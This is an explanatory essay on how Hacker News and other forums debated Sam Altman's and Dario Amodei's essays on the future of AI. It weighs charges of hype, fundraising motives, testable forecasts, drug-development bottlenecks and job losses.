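# How Hacker News received Dario Amodei's and Sam Altman's essays on the future of AI

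## The three essays and the forum that discussed them

The heads of two leading AI companies published three essays about the future they expected AI to bring. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) and *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). Both men foresee much faster scientific progress and great prosperity, and both say AI carries serious risks. People argued over these claims on Hacker News, a website where programmers and startup workers share and discuss links. The arguments there concern three questions: whether the essays are hype (claims stronger than the evidence for them, made to attract money, customers or attention), whether the benefits would arrive as promised, and whether to believe what either man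 says about the risks.

### Hacker News and Altman's place in it

Y Combinator, which gives very young startups money and advice in return for shares, runs Hacker News. Its co-founder Paul Graham started the site in 2007. A user submits a link, and other users vote for it; the votes appear as points. Anyone with an account can comment on the link, and users call its page of comments a thread.

Votes move a submission up the Hacker News list and age moves it down, but complaints from users or a moderator's intervention can also change its position. On one listing, a link with 7 points after nine hours ranked 91st, while an article about drawing with text characters, with 1,325 points after three days, ranked 94th. A submission with many points can also have relatively few comments, because people vote for things they admire or want others to see and comment where there is something to dispute.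 The article about text drawing had 149 comments, while a news story one place below it, about Porsche's sales of electrified cars, had 703 comments and about a third as many points.

For a sense of scale, the most-upvoted story on Hacker News on one day in May 2026 had 1,404 points and 697 comments. It linked to a post by a programmer who believed that entire companies were "under AI psychosis". The third story on that day's list had 494 points.

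After ChatGPT appeared, the site's best-known moderator, who posts as "dang", wrote that the moderators had already banned a few accounts that seemed to be filling threads with machine-written comments, and that they would keep banning such accounts despite "a margin of error". Dang thought the better remedy was for people to write better comments than the software could. Readers of the later threads about AI therefore cannot be certain that a person wrote every comment.

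Altman has long-standing ties to Hacker News and its owner, Y Combinator. He took part in Y Combinator's first programme as a founder in 2005 and was its president from 2014 to 2019. He posts on Hacker News as sama, and his submissions between late 2016 and 2021 include Y Combinator announcements, lectures from its startup course, his own blog posts and news from OpenAI. Their scores varied widely. "Time to Take a Stand", posted in January 2017, drew 1,131 points and 992 comments, and a thank-you note to dang and a fellow moderator drew 950 points in November 2018. A link he posted in November 2021 about a $500 million investment in the fusion company Helion had one point.

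Altman also argued in the threads. In a 2020 comment, kept under *sama's comments*, he wrote that people should be impressed by GPT-3, then OpenAI's new language model, but should "also recognize the distance from here to AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most mental work. He thought it was responsible to treat AGI as a real near-term possibility and prepare for it. One user replied by asking why governments should not arrest the people trying to build it. By the time of the essays, users of the site had been arguing directly with Altman about AI for at least four years.

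### What Altman and Amodei claimed

Altman's short essay *The Intelligence Age*, published on 23 September 2024, makes its central argument in a few lines. "In three words: deep learning worked," he writes. Deep learning means training large networks of simple computing units on data. Altman attributes recent progress to these systems getting predictably better as companies gave them more data and computing power. He expects this to continue, and though he grants that many details remain unsolved, he calls it a mistake to get distracted by any one of them.

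In the essay's most widely repeated sentence, Altman says it is possible that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental work, will exist "in a few thousand days (!)". He adds that it may take longer, but he is confident of getting there. The next day, Morris (2024) reported the forecast in *Fortune*, in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*. Two thousand days from publication falls in March 2030 and three thousand in December 2032, so the forecast is loose even without the caveat that it may take longer. Altman also does not show how he gets from the trend to the number. The trend is a reason to expect better systems, but it is not enough by itself to predict when they will reach a particular level.

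Altman expects AI to give each person a team of virtual experts and each child a virtual tutor. Later, he expects it to bring a fix for the climate, a space colony and "the discovery of all of physics". He writes that the path to this future "is paved with compute, energy, and human will", and that without enough chips and electricity, AI will become a scarce resource that nations fight wars over and that mostly serves the rich. OpenAI was itself a very large buyer of computing power, and Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, wondered whether the essay's timing was related to the company's funding round of more than $6 billion.

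Altman closes by predicting significant change in labour markets, good and bad, but he has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do". He writes that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter, and that a lamplighter who could see the present would find its prosperity unimaginable. The comparison is more convincing for later generations than for the lamplighters who lose their jobs, and Altman does not discuss what happens to those workers in the meantime.

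Amodei's essay, which followed within weeks, is many times longer and much more explicit about its assumptions. Amodei opens by explaining why he usually writes about risk. People take him for a pessimist, he says, when in fact he dwells on the risks because they are all that stands between humanity and a very good future. He gives four further reasons for having said little about the benefits:

- Market forces will deliver most of the benefits anyway, whereas effort can change the odds of the dangers, so attention to risk has more leverage.
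- AI companies that praise AI sound like propagandists. He thinks it bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a trader's phrase for promoting what one already owns.
- He dislikes it when company leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation.
- Talk of radical futures tends to arrive with science-fiction trappings, such as uploaded minds, that put most people off.

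He wrote the essay all the same because he thinks that people need something to hope for as well as something to fear.

Amodei's argument depends on his definition of "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, from sending messages to directing laboratory equipment. It can work on its own on tasks that take days or weeks, asking for clarification as a good employee would. It runs in millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either separately or together. He summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, but his forecasts cover the five to ten years after it exists, so a reader can reject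 the date and still accept the forecasts.

Amodei thinks the pace of change from such a country of geniuses would fall between two extremes. He rejects the view that everything would change within seconds or days, because building hardware and running experiments takes time. He also rejects the view that extra intelligence would add very little because data or society sets the pace. Instead, he borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, more pilots hardly help. Amodei similarly asks how far extra intelligence helps with a given task before something else limits progress. The possible limits he lists are the speed of the outside world (cells take time to grow, for example), missing data, problems too chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He argues that, over time, intelligence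 finds ways around many of these, but not around physics.

Amodei applies this to five fields: biology and physical health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. His most famous prediction is about biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in the field. He believes talent limits the rate of these discoveries more than laboratory time does. The same few people make many of the discoveries, which often come years late. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to see that it could edit genes. If powerful AI made such discoveries ten times as fast, biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, which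 he calls the "compressed 21st century". He is very sceptical that it could make a century's progress in a single year, because experiments take a minimum amount of time and some must wait for the results of others.

The results Amodei lists include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, reducing cancer deaths and cases by 95% or more, curing most mental illness and extending the human lifespan to about 150 years. He says that he used no rigorous method to produce the list and that its details will almost certainly be wrong. But he sets out the steps that lead to it, so a critic can identify which one fails.

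In *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June 2025, Altman moved from forecasting the takeoff to announcing it. The essay begins: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, past which nothing can return. Takeoff is the period in which AI progress speeds up sharply, partly because AI helps to build better AI. The "singularity" in the title is a term that the futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised in a 2005 book, which predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of people and computers around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). Altman describes a singularity that arrives "bit by bit", in which each wonder soon seems routine and the curve of progress looks steep ahead but flat in hindsight.

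Altman argues that takeoff has begun, since AI already speeds up AI research. He says scientists have told him they are two or three times as productive as before. He calls the present arrangement "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he grants that it is not the same as a system rewriting its own code unaided. He also describes two feedback loops in the physical economy. Revenue from AI pays for more datacentres, and robots may in time build more robots, along with the factories that make chips.

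Altman makes his dated predictions in three sentences, each worded less confidently than the last. He states as fact that agents capable of "real cognitive work" have arrived in 2025, writes that 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights", and says only that robots able to do physical tasks "may" arrive in 2027. He does not say how new an insight must be or which tasks would count, so critics and defenders can later disagree about whether the same event fulfils a prediction. He is blunter about jobs than he was in 2024, writing of "whole classes of jobs going away", though he expects growing wealth to make new policies affordable. In a brief passage on risk, he proposes first solving the alignment problem, which means making sure that AI systems pursue what people really want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

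### The threads and what they can show

*The Intelligence Age* reached Hacker News on the day it came out. Hacker News Recap, a podcast written and voiced using AI, listed it among that day's top ten posts in its episode *September 23rd, 2024* (2024). Four days later, Trencseni (2024), in *ChatGPT's critique of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's vision of the AI future*, called it "widely discussed" on the site. A user named firloop submitted *The Gentle Singularity* on 10 June 2025, and a snapshot of the site's newest submissions shows comments within the hour. Later that month, Teever submitted a critic's reply, *This is The Gentle Singularity?* Three hours later, it had one comment ("Well, maybe") and 3 points.

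The comments quoted in this section come from related threads on GPT-3, that critic's reply, takeoff speed and two of Altman's other posts, not from the threads under the three essays.

A thread is good evidence that someone made an argument, and its replies show which objections were answered. It doesn't reliably show what programmers as a group believe, because only a few people comment and they choose to do so. *The Gentle Singularity* had nearly 600,000 readers, according to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026). Even if a thread had as many comments as the top story of that day in May 2026, each from a different reader of the essay, the commenters would be about one in 860 readers.

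Points are little help in judging how readers received an essay, because a vote can mean "read this" as easily as "this is right". In March 2026 a user submitted an old blog post by Altman, *AI (2014)*, which received 55 points in an hour, though one of the first comments said it showed Altman "has no idea about AI". Replies tend to address whatever is easiest to quote. That thread opened with a reader quibbling with a parenthesis about chess. The thread on Altman's later essay *Abundant Intelligence* opened with a reader who quoted a sentence about building in the United States and asked, "Did Donald call him ?" Altman's writing met similar scorn on OpenAI's own forum, where a commenter on *The Gentle Singularity*, in the thread *Sam Altman's a new blog post* (2025), compared him to an AI that can produce only platitudes.

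Users of the site also make claims about its general opinion, and these need the same care. In July 2025, s-macke submitted a post by Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, who argued against a fast takeoff partly because science has to wait for real-world experiments. A commenter called neom felt that this had long been the consensus "around these halls" and had "nodded at" more comments saying so than they could count. This is good evidence that the argument was familiar on Hacker News by then, but weak evidence of consensus, because people who remember the comments they agreed with have no similar record of the ones they skipped, or of users who disagreed and wrote nothing.

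## The accusation of hype

Commenters who call the essays hype are making one or more of four charges, and they rarely say which:

- The claim is false. The evidence that matters here is about the technology: what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and, once the date arrives, whether the predicted thing happened.
- The author does not believe it. Useful evidence includes what he does when his own money or position is at stake, and whether he said the same thing before he had a reason to.
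- The author profits if others believe it. Funding rounds, shareholdings and sales bear on this.
- It is too vague to test. A reader can judge this from the text alone, by asking what would have to happen for the prediction to fail.

A chief executive can make a great deal of money from a claim about his product that he sincerely believes, whether or not it is true. In a January 2026 Hacker News thread about an article critical of Altman, one user compared him to Elizabeth Holmes, whose company Theranos sold blood tests that did not work. Another user, mlinsey, thought lying about what a product does now was "very different" from making predictions about future products that turn out to be overhyped. A third replied that both are blatant lies told for personal gain, but assumed rather than showed that Altman did not believe his own predictions.

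### The money behind the essays

The charge that the essays were written for profit is the easiest to support. TechSpot pointed out that OpenAI was trying to raise between $6 billion and $6.5 billion when *The Intelligence Age* appeared. Anthropic was reportedly seeking money at a $40 billion valuation when Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, and The Verge (2024) joked that a company asking for such sums had better have "godly reasons". eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic CEO* (2024) quoted an article that called the essay "a pitch for investors". OpenAI was also raising money around the time of *The Gentle Singularity*. One Hacker News commenter said it raised $8.3 billion at a $300 billion valuation within about two months of the essay.

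The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because these companies raise money so often that almost anything they publish will appear close to a funding round. Siegler, who raised the question about Altman's first essay, also listed more ordinary explanations, including the recent launch of OpenAI's o1 model and a little free time after weeks of fundraising. Still, both men stood to gain if investors believed them.

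Users of Slashdot, an older technology news site, briefly discussed whether being promotional undermines the claims in *The Intelligence Age*, in the comments on *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Anticipates Superintelligence In 'a Few Thousand Days'* (2024). A user called BlueCoder wrote that the essay was "just promotion", but that this made its claims neither true nor false. For a credible opinion, BlueCoder wanted someone who studies the subject and gains nothing either way. Another user, dfghjk, agreed that the essay was promotion but thought this counted against its claims. In dfghjk's view, if Altman truly believed a breakthrough was close, he would not be posting about it and "begging money off of other people".

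BlueCoder has the stronger argument. Altman's essay says that superintelligence will take enormous amounts of computing power and electricity. Someone who believed that and wanted to build it would have to ask other people for money, but so would someone who was only pretending to believe it, so the fundraising does little to show which is true of Altman. It is a good reason to give his word less weight and look for other evidence, but it isn't evidence that he is wrong.

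The same motive can also explain opposite statements. In the summer of 2025 Altman said that AI was in a bubble. In a Hacker News thread about his remark, nilkn argued that a crash was plausible but that language models were nowhere near their peak. Another user, aurareturn, offered several selfish reasons for Altman to talk the market down. OpenAI had just raised money and would not need more for a while, aurareturn argued, and a gloomier mood would make other AI companies cheaper to buy, reduce competition for researchers and scare investors away from rivals. Another user replied that Altman needs the excitement to continue, because without new funding OpenAI would go bankrupt immediately. Both explanations are plausible, but if self-interest can account for Altman praising AI and for Altman calling it a bubble, a reader can infer very little about either statement from his self-interest.

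Amodei says in his essay that he means his predictions "earnestly and sincerely", but an insincere writer could say the same. He also says that everything in it "could very easily be wrong", which is unusual in a sales pitch, though a careful salesman might include it to seem candid. The Verge objected more bluntly that "today's AI can do exactly none of what Amodei imagines". That was fair as a description of 2024, but the essay is about a system that did not yet exist. Ars Technica made two separate criticisms of Altman in April 2026. It said many of his statements seem more like "hustles" or "pitches" than serious thought, and that even if he means them, they often read like a teenager's first science-fiction novel.

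### "A few thousand days"

The charge of vagueness fits Altman's remark that superintelligence is possible "in a few thousand days (!)" better than any other sentence in the three essays. Morris (2024) took the range to be 2,000 to 5,000 days, while Futurism, consulting a dictionary, allowed up to 8,000. Counted from the essay's publication on 23 September 2024, these readings give the following end dates.

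| Days | End date |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | March 2030 |
| 3,000 | December 2032 |
| 4,000 | September 2035 |
| 5,000 | June 2038 |
| 8,000 | August 2046 |

Slashdot's summary added to the confusion. It noted that a thousand days is about 2.7 years and called this much sooner than the five years most experts give, but Altman had written "a few thousand" days, and even 2,000 days is longer than five years.

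Slashdot users thought the wording was deliberate. rgmoore wrote that the interval was short enough that every business would need to plan around Altman's company, but too long for anyone to hold him to it. Another user guessed that OpenAI was quietly lowering investors' expectations while making the delay sound exciting. On Lemmy, a network of independently run forums, most of the responses were jokes. One user looked forward to prosperity in "a few hundred million seconds" (3,000 days is about 259 million seconds), and another placed the essay between marketing to investors and "occult prophecy". The best forecast in any of these discussions came from HiThere on Slashdot, who expected a basic form of AGI in about 4,000 days, give or take 750. That range runs from August 2033 to September 2037, which is specific enough to be proved wrong.

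Altman wrote that superintelligence in a few thousand days was "possible" and that it might take longer, so missing any particular date would not prove him wrong. By 5 December 2026, 803 days had passed since he published the essay, and even on the shortest reading of his forecast, more than three years remained. The forecast is still informative, since a person who thought superintelligence was a century away would not have written it. But Altman gave no probability, so the forecast can't be scored.

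The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, pointed out that the timeline in Altman's essay matches the phrase "within the next ten years" in an earlier OpenAI statement. This is modest evidence that Altman was sincere and not just writing for the funding round, since he did not invent a new date for the investors of September 2024. However, OpenAI also had investors to please when it made the earlier statement.

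Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, did not find the essays vague. He said Altman and Amodei were making "very bold, very testable predictions" and that it would be clear remarkably soon whether they were right. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, published in Faster, Please!, quoted him and replied that so far only the chief executives' words and the flow of investment pointed to a short timeline. It found no sign of one in broad economic data, business adoption or the behaviour of financial markets.

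Mollick is right about some of the predictions. Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* gives years for its claims. Amodei's essay is specific about results, but its five to ten years start when powerful AI exists, so the count cannot begin until people agree that it does. The essay is also less specific about economics than about biology. In the MetaFilter thread about it, *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right*, the user "allegedly" complained that it was "remarkably unclear who is paying for this".

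### The argument that Altman was preparing to leave

Hacker News users discussed at length whether Altman believes what he writes in October 2024, after one of them submitted an Atlantic article titled "It's Time to Stop Taking Sam Altman at His Word". The submission drew 703 points and 598 comments. The comments are about the article and OpenAI's conduct, not *The Intelligence Age*, which had appeared shortly before.

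Some commenters thought the article itself was weak. One summarised its case as a claim that laypeople feel the technology has stalled, a complaint that Altman is a dealmaker and no physicist, and a list of AI's harms. None of these shows that Altman disbelieves what he says. A user named lolinder made a more careful argument, which tried to infer Altman's beliefs from what his company was doing. It runs roughly like this:

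1. OpenAI had spent the excitement meant for GPT-5, its expected next big model, on two lesser ones, GPT-4o and o1. Both were real advances, but rivals could quickly copy them.
2. It had dissolved its safety team.
3. It was turning itself into a for-profit company and was about to give Altman shares.
4. It was promoting AGI more than ever while doing all this.
5. These are the actions of a founder who wants to get out while the price is high.
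6. Someone who sincerely expected AGI soon would not be "eyeing the exit".
7. So Altman did not expect AGI soon.

The comment ended with a forecast based on the consultancy Gartner's "hype cycle", a curve in which excitement about a technology peaks, collapses into a "trough of disillusionment" and then slowly recovers as people find real uses for it. lolinder bet that Altman would be gone by the time AI recovered.

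Other users disputed most of the steps in lolinder's argument. One asked who, apart from possibly Google, had come close to copying GPT-4o or o1, and suggested that design changes like these might protect OpenAI better than size. Another, agentcoops, argued that at about ten years a company has to hand over from the people who gave everything to build it to people who can keep it stable. Because large companies now stay private for so long, agentcoops added, it is important to let long-serving staff sell some of their shares, or they may have to stay on long past exhaustion. This explains share sales and senior departures well, but it addresses lolinder's premise less well, since that concerned new shares for Altman.

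The for-profit conversion has a simpler explanation, which came up elsewhere in the thread. One user thought OpenAI had to make a profit within two years or its new funding would turn into a loan. Another corrected this by quoting The New York Times, which reported that the company had two years to *become* a for-profit business or the funding would turn into debt. The investors had made conversion a condition of their money, so OpenAI would have had to agree to something like it whether Altman planned to leave or to stay for decades.

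The argument depends mostly on its sixth step, which __MatrixMan__ questioned by asking why anyone would still need a company if AGI were really close. The AGI could manage itself better than its makers could, __MatrixMan__ reasoned, so "job's done, time to get a different hobby". The comment was half joking, and others objected that AGI need not be smarter than the best people and that a founder would surely want to be known for creating it. Still, the comment shows that the sixth step is not obvious, since someone might leave early out of disbelief or because they think the work is nearly finished.

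Another user thought OpenAI's conduct fitted total confidence even better, because Altman wanted more personal control over the most valuable technology ever made. lolinder answered that OpenAI was no longer far ahead. Its big news that week was a belated effort to catch up with a feature of Anthropic's Claude, and its best models scored only marginally higher in a popular ranking than rivals' models, including one that Meta gave away. lolinder thought Altman was clever enough to see this and would sell at the top. This is a reasonable point about competition, but it is evidence about Altman's confidence in OpenAI more than his confidence in AI, since he could expect AGI within a few years and also expect somebody else to build it first.

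One commenter wrote that a chief executive's job is not to tell the truth, and that the truth is more often the opposite of what he says. Another asked whether the sceptics were unable to imagine an honest chief executive. When a user wondered what OpenAI would be worth if GPT-5 turned out not to exist, someone replied that neither Altman nor anyone else knew whether the next big leap would come, because that is the nature of research. If that is right, Altman was overstating his confidence, which is a lesser fault than lying.

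### How the predictions stood in December 2026

Only the charge that the essays' claims are false can be settled by waiting, and two years have settled part of it. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights, and it did. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). The three preprints OpenAI withdrew the next day had the same sign error. About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

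Terence Tao (November 2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*, described another proof, which the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had produced with heavy help from AI. It showed that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even with no outside force acting on the fluid. A sceptic might credit the mathematicians with the insight, but it is much harder to credit people with the insight in OpenAI's manuscripts. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It made no reported headway on roughly nine in ten of them, but Altman had predicted only that such systems would arrive, not that they would always succeed.

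Altman wrote that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. The prediction has another year to run, but it is hard to see how it could fail, because taken literally it was already true when he wrote it. Robots had welded cars for decades, and driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities. He presumably meant more general robots, since the same essay imagines humanoid robots that mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories in order to build more robots.

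Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026". In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it could be as little as one or two years away, but perhaps considerably further. His earliest date had therefore slipped by about a year in fifteen months. Slashdot users had mocked this pattern, saying that AI is always the same number of years away.

The technology was still moving quickly. In the January essay, Amodei cited an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's best model could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person about four hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported figures of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a newer and harder set of tasks, and found that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Amodei's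 definition requires work lasting days or weeks and better-than-Nobel ability in most fields. Public models had reached the bottom of that range of task lengths, with even odds of success on tasks with checkable answers, but they did not meet the whole definition. "As early as 2026" was too early for the models the public could use, but not absurdly so. If the doubling continued, the measure would pass 160 hours, or a working month, in the second half of 2027.

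The sceptics' technical forecasts did worse. In the Atlantic thread, one user compared training data to fossil fuel, which took ages to form and which companies were quickly using up, and expected little further gain from training models on more of it. Another replied that companies were generating new data, and that o1 had shown a second way to improve results, by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. The reply has held up much better. Doubts about the scale of spending have also held up poorly. One commenter thought that Altman's reported request for $7 trillion, mostly for chip factories, showed "a staggering lack of grounding in reality". By late October 2026, five large technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, much of it for data centres and equipment, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*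 (The Next Web, October 2026). The size of these commitments doesn't prove that they are wise, but it makes $7 trillion look less unrealistic.

Contrary to lolinder's bet, Altman did not cash out and leave. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and he was still its chief executive in July 2026, when he told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", a claim Riemer and Peter (2026) disputed in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. But lolinder was right about competition. Two years after the bet, OpenAI still had no safe lead, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026) headed its report on the company's newest model *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*. Altman's departure was supposed to reveal that he did not believe in AGI, so his staying removes most of the support for that claim. It does not prove that he did believe, since the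 head of a fast-growing company has plenty of other reasons to stay.

In July 2026, Altman said that for the first time in more than a decade he had been thinking about "what is the next thing". Fortune reported that he was looking past superintelligence to whatever follows it. Although lolinder might have cited the remark, Fortune's account is much closer to __MatrixMan__'s description of a man who thinks the job is nearly done and has begun to wonder about a different hobby.

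## Whether the promised benefits would arrive

AI could become as capable as Altman and Amodei expect and still be slow to improve people's lives. In a 2024 Hacker News thread about an essay on the singularity by the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, one user wrote that "Smart isn't the limiting factor of progress". Building consensus, getting funding, and waiting for results or for parts to ship often slow progress, and a more intelligent machine would face the same delays.

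### The bottleneck argument

The objection is that progress needs experiments, trials, money and consent as well as ideas, and that more intelligence does little to speed up anything but the ideas. On this view, even a huge increase in intelligence would bring only a modest increase in progress. Amodei agrees that progress needs more than ideas, but he thinks intelligence can greatly reduce the delays.

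Suppose a new drug takes ten years, with three for research and seven for clinical trials in people. These figures are made up.

| Illustrative case | Research (years) | Trials (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Research ten times faster | 0.3 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Instant research | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Research and trials ten times faster | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

Making the research ten times faster saves only 27% of the total time. The part of a job that stays slow limits the gain from speeding up the rest, a rule programmers know as Amdahl's law. Getting the drug to patients ten times sooner would require shortening the trials as well.

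But the table shows how long one drug takes, whereas Amodei's forecast is about how much biology gets done. If AI produced ten times as many good drugs and they all went through trials side by side, patients would wait 7.3 years for the first and then get ten times as many new drugs every year. That would take far more trials, each needing its own patients, doctors and funding.

In April 2026, a Hacker News user called the idea of AI curing diseases "so silly", seeing no plausible way for language models to make basic biology or human trials ten times faster or cheaper. Another had more hope for specialised tools and pointed to Isomorphic Labs, Google's drug-discovery spin-off, which was using AI to design cancer drugs. Someone replied that this only makes it cheaper to come up with drugs to test and doesn't increase the number of trials that can run.

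Another user asked what would happen if AI could predict with about 70% accuracy which treatments would succeed. The reply was "What if I could flap my arms and fly to the moon?", followed by a fairer complaint that nobody had offered evidence that language models could make such predictions. The question deserved a better answer, because prediction can help researchers find more effective treatments with the same number of trials.

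If one in ten drugs entering trials works, a model that is right 70% of the time, both about drugs that work and about those that don't, would select 34 of every 100 candidates, and 7 of those would work. About one trial in five would then succeed, twice the original rate, but the model would also have rejected three good drugs. At 95% accuracy, about two trials in three would succeed. Even a perfect model could only raise the success rate tenfold. So 70% accuracy would be well worth having, but it would fall far short of the acceleration Amodei describes.

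Both threads also discussed AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In 2024 one user called it a direct example of AI letting scientists bypass experiments. Others replied that researchers still have to check its predictions, though it helps them decide what is worth checking. The first side then proposed testing 10,000 randomly chosen predictions, arguing that if no more than one failed, scientists could trust the rest about 99.99% of the time. A sceptic answered that running all those experiments was "the bottleneck the model was trying to avoid in the first place".

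The sceptic is right about the first 10,000 predictions but not about the millions that might follow, because checking a sample takes the same work however many predictions there are. In April 2026 a different user made the stronger objection that knowing a protein's shape is a small part of developing a drug, and that there is a "massive gap" between knowing the shape and knowing how a drug will affect a body.

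The user who started the 2024 argument also asked what would stop each new problem from being exponentially harder than the last. This objection is weaker against Amodei than it first appears, because he measures his "compressed 21st century" by what human biologists would have achieved without AI, and they would have run into the harder problems too.

### Amodei's answer

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists things that limit what intelligence can achieve, from slow-growing cells to laws and habits, and his list covers nearly everything the commenters raised. He grants that these limits would hold powerful AI back heavily at first, but he expects it to get around many of them, for example by developing experiments on cells in a dish to replace experiments on live animals.

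Amodei also says that by AI in biology he means a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, directs laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new methods of measurement. He says people often picture a tool for analysing data instead, which is no use when the data is bad. Objections to AlphaFold or today's chatbots therefore don't directly address his forecast, though they are fair objections to the claim that existing tools will soon cure cancer.

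Amodei blames bureaucracy for some of the delay in clinical trials, but thinks much of it comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. The statistics support him, since the number of patients needed to detect an effect falls roughly with the square of its size. A drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. If AI designs much better drugs, the trials get smaller, and researchers can recruit for them faster.

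His example is the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months but, he thinks, should have approved in about two. He supposes that a drug could take about a year from start to finish, as in the last row of the table. He considers this pace compatible with transforming medicine in five to ten years, if many drugs are in development at once and each needs only a few rounds of trial and error.

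The COVID-19 vaccines are a favourable case, though. The virus was spreading so fast that the trials quickly collected enough infections to compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated, and governments paid for production before the results were in. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's has to wait years to see who becomes ill, however good the drug is. Researchers must also treat about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, no matter how effective the drug is.

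Amodei sees part of this problem. He says anti-ageing drugs will need a faster way of testing because ageing takes decades, and that scientists might double the human lifespan without being able to confirm it within his five-to-ten-year timeframe. He hopes better laboratory models and simulations will reduce the need for human trials. His argument is strongest for severe illnesses where a good drug works quickly, and much weaker for prevention and longer life, which are among his most striking promises.

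Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, gives some idea of what AI had changed by 2025. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule, and says it got from the protein to the molecule in about 18 months. Xu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature Medicine* on a 12-week trial with 71 patients. The group taking 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while the placebo group lost an average of 20. The result is promising, but each of these groups had fewer than 20 people. Human testing had begun by early 2022, and more than three years later the drug still needed larger trials. AI seems to have shortened the research considerably but hardly shortened the trials, as the commenters would have expected. However, powerful AI in Amodei's sense did not exist when Insilico designed the drug.

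### Jobs

New medical treatments have to wait for cells to grow, trials to finish and regulators to give approval, but an AI that can do an analyst's job through a computer needs only an employer willing to use it. Users who are right that medicine will change slowly therefore have little reason to feel safe about their own jobs, and many people could lose work years before the cures arrive.

The essays cover jobs in less depth than science. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman expected most jobs to change more slowly than people think, and VentureBeat described his mention of people losing work to AI as "a cursory nod". In *The Gentle Singularity*, he imagined that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think people today have "fake jobs". He hoped that future jobs would look just as fake to us and feel just as important to the people doing them. He also thought people have a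 lasting advantage over AI, because they care what other people think and do and don't care much about machines.

*Where Sam Altman Gets It Terribly Wrong*, a blog post from a couple of weeks after the first essay, objects to Altman's claim that nobody looks back and wishes to be a lamplighter. It cites a Deloitte study in which 87.7% of people had no passion for their work, and argues that at least a few would probably prefer lighting lamps. But disliking a job is different from wanting an old one back. The post makes a better point with the economist John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that new technology would cut the working week to 15 hours within about a century. People have since become far richer and still work much longer, so even if Altman is right about future wealth, he may be wrong about what it will do for people.

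Amodei makes a more careful argument. He says that as long as AI does only 90% of a job, the worker who does the other 10% becomes much more productive, and that 10% expands to keep almost everyone employed. This depends on demand. A worker who does only a tenth of the job can produce up to ten times as much, so people will stay employed only if customers want that much more or the surplus workers find other work. People may well want ten times as much software, but few companies want to run their payroll ten times as often. Amodei expects that the remaining human share of the work will not keep people employed in the long run, once AI is cheap and better than people at nearly everything. He says a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, would probably be only a small part of the solution, and admits he has no clear answer.

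By January 2026 Amodei was much gloomier about the short run. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years (Fortune, 2026). In the Hacker News thread about that essay, a user just starting out in technology described feeling "no hope of ever living a fruitful and meaningful life" and wondered whether everyone under 30 had the same anxiety.

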